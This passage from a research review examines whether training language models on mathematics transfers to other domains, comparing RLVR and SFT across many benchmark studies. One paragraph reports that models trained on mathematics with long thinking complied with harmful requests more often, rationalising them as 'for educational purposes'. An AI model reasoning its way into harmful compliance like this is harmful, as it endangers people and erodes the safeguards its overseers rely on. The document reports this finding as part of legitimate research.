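$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\frac{R_b^{\text{after}} - R_b^{\text{before}}}{R_b^{\text{before}}},$$

where $R_b$ is the score on test $b$ and $n_g$ is the number of tests in the group. The index is the gain outside mathematics as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

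$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{maths}}}.$$

An index of 100 means the group gained as much as mathematics did, relative to where it started. A negative index means training on mathematics made the group's performance worse.

The index is weak because it divides each gain by the starting score. In other reasoning, the RLVR model's scores rose by 35%, 37%, 511% and 7% of their starting values. The 511% rise was on ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7, and it accounts for 87% of the group's total gain. CoQA, where the base model scored 10.0, accounts for 88% of the gain on the non-reasoning tests. The next table shows the index recomputed from the scores above.

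| | As printed | Recomputed | Without ACPBench and CoQA | Also without the two AIME tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, other reasoning | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 | 79 |
| RLVR, non-reasoning | 29.3 | 29.3 | 4.6 | 25 |
| SFT with thinking, other reasoning | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 | −5 |
| SFT with thinking, non-reasoning | −41.2 | −41.2 | −37.4 | −387 |

Without ACPBench and CoQA, the RLVR model's apparently strong transfer nearly disappears. But the base model also scored very low on the two AIME tests, which inflates the gain in mathematics that the index divides by. If we leave those out as well, the index goes back up to 79 and 25. The index can't measure how much transferred, because it swings from 79 to 15 and back depending on three or four tests with low starting scores.

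Percentage points are less volatile. If ACPBench and CoQA are excluded, the RLVR model gained an average of 9.5 points on the other-reasoning tests and 4.0 on the non-reasoning ones, compared with 26 in mathematics. Points on different tests aren't equivalent either, but these figures are a fairer summary. They show clear transfer to science and programming, and a little to the rest.

Recalculating the other-reasoning index without ACPBench strengthens the case for RLVR over SFT. With ACPBench included, the SFT model with thinking scores slightly higher on the index than the RLVR model. Without it, losses in programming and medicine cancel out the SFT model's gain in science.

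Huan and colleagues also used the index to audit more than 20 open reasoning models, most of them from other developers. In their main results table, all nine models trained by SFT have a negative non-reasoning index, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning have a positive one. On other reasoning tests, 14 of the 15 models have a positive index, so the failures to transfer that the paper emphasises are mostly on the non-reasoning tests.

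The highest non-reasoning index in that table, 104.5, belongs to a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1, while its scores on the other two tests fell. By this index, the model transferred best, even though its average over the four tests fell slightly, from 17.7 to 17.6.

The audit also compares models with different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models started from models that could already follow instructions, so their scores on the non-reasoning tests had a lot of room to fall. All six reinforcement-learning models started from base models, which had more room to improve. One pair avoids this problem because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were trained on the same broad set of problems. The version trained by reinforcement learning has a non-reasoning index of 38.9, and the SFT version has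 −56.6. This pair is much stronger evidence for the claim about SFT than the rest of the table, although its training data went well beyond mathematics.

### Learning to answer in the required form

A base model often fails to give an answer that an automatic grader will recognise. Further training on any subject may fix this. If training on mathematics raises a model's planning score in this way, the gain is useful, but it is not evidence that learning mathematics made the model better at planning.

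ACPBench looks like a case of this. Huan and colleagues used only its multiple-choice questions, and even with nine options per question, random guessing would have beaten the base model's 10.7%. After training, all three copies scored between 65% and 69%. The copy trained without thinking gained only 3 points on AIME 2024, compared with about 40 for the other two, but it had the highest ACPBench score. If better mathematics had caused the improvement in planning, that copy should have improved least.

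Much of the apparent forgetting may also come from the format of the models' answers. HaluEval tests whether models can tell true content from false, so guessing should score about 50%. A model that scored 2.3% must usually have answered in a form that the grader could not match, because losing the ability to recognise falsehoods would only have lowered its score to about 50%.

The audit includes a strong check on this. Huan and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, the finished version of the same base model, both with and without thinking. The model has the same parameters in both modes, so forgetting can't explain any difference in performance between them.

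| Test | Qwen3-14B without thinking | Qwen3-14B with thinking | Base model after SFT with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 44.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| IFEval | 90.5 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | 70.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| MC-TACO | 74.9 | 66.1 | 38.2 |

On three of the four tests, switching on thinking lowers the scores to almost exactly the SFT model's level. The SFT model had learned to imitate a model in thinking mode, so it probably inherited the same mismatch with these graders. On the fourth, MC-TACO, the SFT model did much worse than Qwen3-14B did in either mode, so some of its loss there may be real. The mismatch can't be due to thinking alone, because the copy trained without thinking also had very low scores on CoQA and HaluEval.

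People who use the model may not care whether it has lost knowledge or only adopted an unsuitable style. Someone who asks for a one-word answer and gets a page of deliberation has a worse product. But a developer can correct an unsuitable style with little training, while restoring lost knowledge may take a lot more.

### Why on-policy training does less damage

Huan and colleagues favour the explanation that SFT pushes the model further from its original behaviour than RLVR does. In one test, they gave the model the same questions before and after training and recorded the activity in each layer. They reduced these records to two principal components and measured how far the average position had moved. On mathematics questions, it moved 8.5 units for the RLVR model and about 20 for the two SFT models.

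On the non-reasoning tests, though, the internal shift was nearly the same for the RLVR model (36.9 units) and the SFT model with thinking (38.2), but their average scores were 53 and 21. The SFT model without thinking shifted about three times as far (113.7 units), yet it did better than the SFT model with thinking. The size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to how much performance a model loses.

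The changes in the models' output are clearer. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. On the instruction-following test, the divergence of next-token probabilities from the base model's was 0.019 after RLVR and 0.283 after SFT without thinking. Huan and colleagues also checked how highly the base model ranked each token in the text the trained models wrote. In a resignation email, the RLVR model's choices differed from the base model's ranking at 14 tokens and the SFT model's at 158. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are typical of the thinking style but don't belong in a resignation email. The SFT text was also longer, which by itself would raise the count.

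The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to on-policy training, meaning training on text the model has just produced. RLVR is on-policy, unlike imitating Qwen3-32B. According to the abstract, on-policy training helps transfer whether the training signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning. If so, reinforcement learning helps mainly because it trains the model on its own output.

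In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal give a reason why on-policy reinforcement learning should protect other abilities. They find that a model forgets more when its KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, is larger. Many ways of answering solve the new task equally well, and on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards those closest to what the model already did. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can move the model arbitrarily far from its original behavior, depending on who wrote the examples.

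A simple case shows how large the difference can be. Let $p$ be the base model's distribution over whole answers to one problem and $q$ the trained model's. The divergence is

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly 25% of the time, 24% in its own plain style and 1% in a teacher's chatty style. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions, every correct answer becomes four times as likely. The divergence from the base model is then $\log 4 \approx 1.4$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the model instead learns to always answer correctly in the teacher's style, the divergence is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Both versions solve the problem every time, but the second has also learned to write differently, and it may carry that over to unrelated tasks. Real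 training only approximates either case.

Rajani, Gema and colleagues also compared the two methods in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, using the same model, the same mathematics problems and similar settings. Reinforcement learning did less damage to performance outside mathematics, but it also brought only minor gains in mathematics. A method that changes a model less will usually do less damage, so a fair comparison should use models that have learned about the same amount. The comparison by Huan and colleagues comes close, since the RLVR model and the SFT model with thinking scored within about 4 points of each other in mathematics.

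### Imitating another model's style

The LessWrong essay *Why Does Off-Model SFT Degrade Capabilities?* reports experiments that trained several student models to imitate other models' replies to ordinary chat requests. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning. Removing the few mathematics problems from the training data made no difference.

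Qwen models also got worse after imitating Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger, so the harm didn't come just from copying weaker teachers. It also didn't come just from training on text to which the student assigned low probability. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher were less probable to the student than the teacher's chat replies, but did much less harm.

The essay's tentative conclusion is that imitation forces a model to reason in an unfamiliar style that it uses badly. Qwen models, for example, normally lay out their mathematics with headings and formulas, but stopped after imitating a small Llama model that rarely does. The best evidence for this explanation is that a small amount of training on the imitating model's own earlier chat replies, which had nothing to do with the tests, usually restored most of the lost performance. A few chat replies can't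 teach olympiad mathematics, so the model must still have had the ability.

The recovery was sometimes incomplete. With up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, the damaged model narrowed the gap to the original model but didn't close it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also stayed somewhat worse when the experimenters had updated all its parameters rather than just a small added set.

This fits the results of Huan and colleagues, even though performance fell on opposite kinds of task. Their model trained on mathematics with long thinking and did worse on tests that called for short answers, while the models in the LessWrong experiments trained on chat and did worse on problems that needed long reasoning. In both cases the style of the training examples spread to tasks it didn't suit. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* describes something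 similar inside the network, where SFT reuses features the base model already had for reasoning and suppresses some other features.

One of the essay's results complicates the on-policy explanation. The experimenters told each model to talk like a pirate, collected its replies, and then trained it on them without that instruction. This training was off-policy, because the model would not normally have written those replies, but it still did little or no harm, except on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate talk. Having written the training text itself may protect a model, even if the text is far from its usual output.

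### Longer training and better examples

SFT on another model's solutions can transfer to other tasks. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same base model and teacher as Huan and colleagues, with 20,480 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, they saw the same pattern: large gains in mathematics, small gains in science and programming, and losses in following instructions. They then continued for eight passes. Scores on many of the tests fell and then recovered, and by the end the model outscored the base model on all nine tests of reasoning and general ability. Scores had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval.

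The model's answers grew much longer at first, then shortened as scores recovered. Early on, the model kept following unproductive ideas. It had picked up the teacher's manner before it could use it well, which again fits the account based on style. Repeating problems helped more than adding new ones. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Too much training can also hurt performance. With sixteen passes at a high learning rate that never decreased, scores dropped on almost all tests, including in mathematics.

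Stopping too early therefore explains part of why SFT did poorly in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, whose model made one and a half passes. It doesn't easily explain the low HaluEval score. After a single pass through 20,000 problems, Ren and colleagues' model scored 75.2% on HaluEval, against 2.3% for Huan and colleagues' SFT model with thinking. Even the untrained base model scored 54.7% on HaluEval in one study and 35.7% in the other, and on MATH500 it scored 77.8% and 60.4%. The two teams must have prompted or graded the model differently, and the 17-point difference on MATH500 is larger than many of the transfer effects that either team reports.

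To help separate form from reasoning, Ren and colleagues also trained another copy of the model on the same problems and solutions with the thinking removed, leaving only the final write-up and answer. This copy learned to give clear, finished answers, but its score on AIME 2024 rose only from 14.7% to 17.0%, while the copy trained with thinking reached 66.0%.

| Test | Base model | Trained without thinking | Trained with thinking | Share of the gain that appears without thinking |
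|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 70.9 | 72.8 | 90% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 58% |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 48.3 | 63.3 | 22% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 40.3 | 55.1 | 16% |

The last column estimates roughly how much of the gain comes from learning to answer properly. The estimate is probably a little high, because the copy without thinking also learned some mathematics. On HaluEval, nearly all of the gain seems to come from learning to answer properly. On graduate science and programming, most of the gain appears only when the model learns to reason at length. This reasoning helps in subjects the training never covered, though whether it is a new ability or one that training brings out is a separate question.

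The subject of the training problems may matter less than the reasoning in the solutions. Another run used problems from Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Training on thinking-style solutions to this one game raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 41.7% and on GPQA Diamond from 44.1% to 53.0%, although its IFEval score fell by about 3 points. Training on a large set of varied mathematics problems with poor solutions made the model worse at almost everything, including MATH500. Countdown training raised the MATH500 score of a weaker base model, InternLM2.5-20B, by under a point, compared with nearly 14 points for Qwen3-14B-Base.

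Other work also suggests that the training recipe matters as much as the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* reports that SFT generalises much better when its examples come from a careful mix of sources and include as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning gets. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, by contrast, the RLVR model made 16 attempts at each problem, over a million in total, while the SFT models had far fewer worked solutions to learn from.

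Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, find that a smaller learning rate, meaning smaller changes to the parameters at each step, greatly reduces the damage from SFT on specialised data. Huan and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times as high for SFT as for RLVR, so some of the forgetting may come from the rate. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the two methods often need different rates. Ren and colleagues found that a low rate made transfer even weaker after a single pass, so it may preserve old abilities without adding much to them.

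Even the successful long runs made the models less safe. After Ren and colleagues trained models on mathematics with thinking, the models complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after reasoning that the request must be "for educational purposes". The same training without thinking weakened safety much less. The long reasoning that improved performance in science and programming therefore also seems to have helped the models justify complying with requests they would otherwise have refused.

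## Which domains transfer to which under reinforcement learning?

A transfer matrix is a table of gains with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The diagonal holds the gains from training and testing on the same domain. Experiments that train only on mathematics fill in one row, which shows how widely that training helps. A column shows how easily one kind of test improves, whatever the training. If several unrelated kinds of training raise scores on one test by about the same amount, they probably all taught the model something basic, such as giving its answer in the required form.

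### Six reasoning domains

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems with answers that a program can check. The problems cover mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out a program's output or input without running it). To test transfer between domains, Cheng, Hao and colleagues took 3,000 problems from each domain and ran reinforcement learning on each set separately, starting from Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

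Mathematics, code and science scores rose readily after training on other domains. Logic, simulation and table scores improved substantially only when the model trained on problems of the same kind. Both model sizes showed this pattern. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models' pre-training had already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could draw on that knowledge.

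Difficulty could explain some of this pattern. Within mathematics and code, easy tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval improved with training on other domains, while AIME24 and LiveCodeBench improved much less. The tests that gained almost nothing, such as ARC-AGI, also had the lowest starting scores.

A further run trained on all 18,000 problems matched or beat each single-domain run on tests in that run's domain. This run included the same 3,000 problems from each domain, so the 15,000 from the other domains did no visible harm, but on many tests they added little.

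Cheng and colleagues tested each model on 13 tasks every ten training steps and reported the version with the best average, which probably makes transfer look better than it was. If a model first improved everywhere and then began to lose ability outside its training domain, the matrix shows its scores from before the loss. Picking the best of many noisy averages also inflates the scores a little.

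Another of their experiments shows how large such losses can be. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics twice, once with problems of mixed difficulty and once with mostly hard ones. The model trained on mostly hard problems scored 5.9 points higher than the other on AIME24 and 6.3 points higher on AMC, another competition test. But it scored 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems (73.1% compared with 82.3%). Its HumanEval accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 training steps. Scores on harder programming and table tests changed less or improved, so the damage was mostly to easy tasks.

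Cheng and colleagues also trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on the full collection and compared them with other developers' models built from the same Qwen2.5 bases. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which focuses on mathematics, beat the GURU model 47.5% to 34.9% on AIME24 and 55.7% to 50.6% on GPQA Diamond. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, it scored 0.5% and the GURU model scored 45.2%. Only the GURU model had trained on such puzzles. The grader gave partial credit, so a score near zero suggests many answers were unfinished or in a form it couldn't read. The gap therefore overstates the difference in reasoning, but the model's strength in mathematics clearly didn't give it a usable ability to solve these puzzles.

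### Structured and unstructured reasoning

GURU doesn't cover law, finance or medicine. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) included all three among its 16 benchmarks. It first compared 18 open models, trained with reinforcement learning by various developers, with the models they were built from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points on the kind of task a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points on other kinds.

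Results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domain, and twelve got worse outside it. Three of those twelve lost between 23 and 28 points each, and without them the average change outside the models' own domains would be a gain of 1.3 points. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner, a coding model, both gained at least 25 points on code, but on everything else the smaller one lost 23 points and the larger one gained 24. Changes in how the models format their answers could easily produce differences this large. The starting model for one finance model scored only 3.26% on PubMedQA, far below what guessing would score on a medical test whose answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe".

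Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on "knowledge-intensive" subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. Overall, none of the copies improved significantly outside its own domain, and the mathematics and code copies got significantly worse outside theirs. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else.

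Hu and colleagues explain this by arguing that mathematics and code are structured, because solutions follow fixed logical steps, while law and medicine require judgement about loosely connected information. In the controlled experiment, training on mathematics helped with code, but neither mathematics training nor code training helped with the knowledge tests. Training on knowledge-intensive problems significantly improved mathematics and left code about the same. They infer that unstructured reasoning includes most of what structured reasoning needs.

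This inference is doubtful because the copy trained on knowledge problems got significantly worse on the knowledge tests. Those problems came from many subjects, while the tests covered medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables. The category may be too loose to count as a single domain, in which case its row and column in the matrix mean little.

The two halves of the study also give opposite results for mathematics and code. In the controlled experiment, training on mathematics improved code more than training on code improved mathematics. Among the existing models, those trained on mathematics gained 4.8 points on code, while those trained on code gained 15.4 points on mathematics. The controlled result is the better evidence because the existing models differ in much more than their training subject.

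Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and got nearly the same result. When they repeated it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.5 points on mathematics and a statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere. They count this as confirmation because the gap between the two gains was again about 5 points. But the same training data gave negative transfer in one model and positive transfer in another.

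### Mathematics, code, general knowledge and databases

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), two of whom had worked on *Breaking Barriers*, got a very different result for mathematics in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing SQL database queries. In each domain, they first trained a teacher with reinforcement learning, then transferred what it had learned to a copy of the original model in which only 3,984 numbers could be adjusted. They compressed those numbers to less than a kilobyte.

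Their main aim was to prove guarantees about accuracy on new problems, so each cell of their matrix is a lower bound. With probability $1-\delta$, a model's true accuracy in a new domain is at least its measured accuracy minus

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of test problems and $n$ the number of attempts at each. They used 4,096 problems and 64 attempts, so at 95% confidence the margin is about 2.4 points. They compare this lower bound with the base model's measured accuracy, so every gain in the matrix is about 2.4 points smaller than the one they measured.

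Even so, nine of the twelve cross-domain results are positive. Mathematics was the most useful training domain, and its largest effect was a gain of 25.9 points on general knowledge, which included medical and legal questions. The worst result is a loss of 4.0 points on mathematics after SQL training, or about 1.6 points without the safety margin.

Answer format may account for part of the gain on general knowledge. In both mathematics and general knowledge, the grader accepted an answer only if the model put it in a marked box, so mathematics training also gave the model practice with the format that the general knowledge test required. SQL answers needed different markers, and models could query the database several times before answering. No model trained in another domain had a lower bound above 13% on SQL.

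### Visual puzzles and games

In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on one category of image-based puzzles at a time and produced a matrix of the results. They held back two kinds of puzzle from each category for testing, so even the diagonal cells, where the training and test categories are the same, measure performance on unfamiliar puzzles. The table shows the change in points from the model's score before this training.

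| Trained on | Algorithms | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score before training* | *3.6* | *31.6* | *5.3* | *1.2* | *36.7* | *7.5* |
| Algorithms | **+0.9** | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | **+16.7** | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | **+6.6** | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | **+0.1** | +8.4 | +3.5 |
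| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | **+9.0** | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | **+6.9** |

Transfer is positive in 25 of the 30 pairings of different training and test domains, but much of the variation depends on the domain tested. Every kind of training raised logic scores by 6 to 10 points, and training on puzzles or algorithms raised them slightly more than training on logic did. Graph training raised logic scores by 8.4 points and graph scores by only 0.1. These results make more sense if all six kinds of training taught a common skill, perhaps reading the image or answering properly, than if graph theory helps with logic.

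Meng and colleagues conclude that broad training transfers well and narrow training poorly. They add up the positive gains in each row. Cognition, which includes mental rotation and completing patterns, comes first with 33.1 points, and geometry comes last with 17.1. But half of cognition's total is its direct gain, the improvement on cognition itself. When every domain's direct gain is left out, algorithms come first with 27.8 and cognition falls to fifth with 16.4, though this is a little unfair to cognition because its row loses the column with the largest gains. Geometry is last either way, and its row has three of the five negative cells. Meng and colleagues suggest that many geometry problems ask for a single measurement, so the model learns to read off an answer when it should work through several steps.

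They also trained the model separately on each of four games. Training on Minesweeper, Sokoban or 2048 raised the score on FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, from almost zero to between 26 and 45. Training on FrozenLake itself raised it to 98. FrozenLake training lowered the score on 2048, a game of merging numbered tiles, by 2.7 points. This was the only decrease among the twelve transfers from one game to another, but no gain exceeded 10 points except those on FrozenLake.

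### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Agents often take dozens of steps on one task, so they can learn habits that help or hurt on other tasks. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in each of five simulated environments and tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), a task that requires a search engine (SearchQA), a game about crafting items (TextCraft), a household (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). Each cell below gives the change in points for a model with 3 billion parameters, then for one with 7 billion.

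| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+72.6 / +57.9** | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | **+18.1 / +14.9** | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | **+59.4 / +47.3** | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | **+78.6 / +65.4** | +2.9 / +5.9 |
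| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | **+24.7 / +21.8** |

The direct gains average 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one, while transfer averages 3.3 and 3.4. Both averages weight each environment equally, so this comparison is fairer than most. Transfer was much greater within a single environment. When the larger model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose by 60 points.

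Better search queries plausibly explain some of the transfer. Before training on SearchQA, the agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into WebShop's search bar. Afterward, it searched for the key details, and the larger model's WebShop score rose by 18.5 points.

In the worst cell, the larger model's score on WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after BabyAI training. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. But the smaller model's WebShop score nearly doubled after the same training, which makes the drop harder to explain. The direction of the effect differs between the two models in six of the 20 off-diagonal cells, so one run is weak evidence about any particular pair of environments.

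Resemblance between environments is also a poor guide to transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that training on Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a grid, helped agents in the simulated science environment SciWorld more than training in the more realistic ALFWorld did. Giving agents richer information about the environment's state was enough to improve transfer.

Developers can train an agent in several environments instead of relying on transfer between them. Xi and colleagues trained agents in one environment after another and found that the agents usually kept their earlier skills. One agent scored 86.5 on WebShop after training there, and 86.3 after further training on TextCraft. On TextCraft, it scored slightly higher than an agent trained only on that game. Training in all five environments in turn worked about as well as mixing them together.

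### From office work to software engineering

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 simulated office tasks. The tasks involved spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web browsing, and a successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 steps. The researchers all work for Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI developers. The company built the environment used in the study and has a financial interest in showing that such training is widely useful.

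| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks held back from training | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing issues in real software) | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (work on a command line) | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 |

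The Surge AI team's training tasks included no software engineering. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, the team didn't use scores on the outside tests to choose which version of the trained model to report. Toolathlon is a less independent test than the others because the training environment reused some of Toolathlon's tools.

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is probably larger than chance variation across the test questions would produce. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same training run, reports 77 tasks, out of 731, that the trained model solved and the original did not. The net gain of 5.8 points is about 42 tasks, so the original must have solved about 35 that the trained model did not. If training had made no difference, a split as uneven as 77 to 35 would occur less than once in 10,000 times. There was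 only one training run, and this calculation doesn't show whether a second would give the same result.

A way of working seems to have transferred. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test of its code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines of code it added fell from 416 to 112. Checking one's work is useful in both spreadsheets and software projects, so it's a plausible explanation for the transfer from one to the other.

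The experiment can't show that reinforcement learning caused the improvement. Before that stage, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6, and it may have picked up good working habits from them. The reward also gave weak attempts some credit for using tools and finishing normally, and learning to do those things could improve scores on any test of agents. Nobody trained a second copy on the same amount of software engineering, so we also can't tell whether office training gave most of the benefit of direct training or only a small part of it.

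Training in an earlier Surge AI environment, which simulates a customer-support department, gave similar gains on tests closer to the training tasks. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements of 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use, compared with 11.4 points on new tasks in the environment itself.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

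Small positive transfer is the most common result. Across the two matrices in *Gym-V*, the two model sizes that Xi and colleagues tested, and the four domains in the work on guarantees, transfer from one domain to another is positive in 73 of 94 cases. Gains on the trained domain are usually much larger, especially for agents. Adding a domain to the training mix reliably improves performance on that domain and does little harm to the others, at least with five or six domains. A developer who needs a particular skill therefore has good reason to train it directly, as developers in Epoch AI's "contingent" world would, even though some transfer occurs.

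The studies disagree most sharply about whether training on mathematics helps with general knowledge. Hu and colleagues found that it didn't, Zhu and colleagues found a large gain, and Huan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning run on mathematics improved results on all twelve of their tests. Different starting models probably explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues' main model had already learned to reason at length, so it had less to gain from practising mathematics, whereas Huan and colleagues started from a base model that hadn't learned to do this. Differences in how the teams graded answers could explain much of the rest.

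The two main explanations of which domains benefit also conflict. According to Hu and colleagues, skills transfer between domains with similarly structured reasoning. Yet in GURU, training on mathematics helped little with logic puzzles and program simulation, which are just as structured. Cheng and colleagues credit familiarity from pre-training. But medical and legal writing is common on the internet, and the controlled experiment in *Breaking Barriers* found that training on mathematics or code did not improve scores on knowledge tests. Neither explanation fits both sets of results, and the studies' starting models and graders differ too much to show which is closer to the truth.

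## Why does training transfer in some cases and not in others?

Training on mathematics could raise a model's science score in several ways. It could bring out an ability the model already had, or teach a way of working that is useful in both subjects. The parameter changes that help with mathematics could also happen to help with science. These explanations are compatible, but each implies that transfer would fail in different cases.

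### Bringing out an existing ability

A base model can often solve problems that it usually gets wrong, perhaps because it tends to start with a bad approach. Training that makes the good approach more common elicits an ability the model already has. If this is most of what reinforcement learning does, wide transfer isn't surprising. Practice on mathematics would make the model reason carefully more often, and scores would rise in every subject where it could already reason that way.

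Researchers look for hidden ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the easier one in 30% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. After training, it solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

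Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR methods make models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but don't add new kinds of reasoning.

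Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely got right. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

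Cheng and colleagues got less uniform results with their GURU models. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained one at $k = 64$, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never did. On zebra puzzles, both trained models solved problems that their base models could not, and the larger one kept improving with more attempts. Since GURU's training data included zebra puzzles, this is evidence that direct training can add an ability, not evidence of transfer. Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format.

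Pass@k also depends on how the model generates its attempts. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so extra attempts add less. Cheng and colleagues found that sampling more randomly recovered part of the loss at large $k$, and they advise treating pass@k as informative but not conclusive. Yue and colleagues tried a similar adjustment, but their trained model still fell behind.

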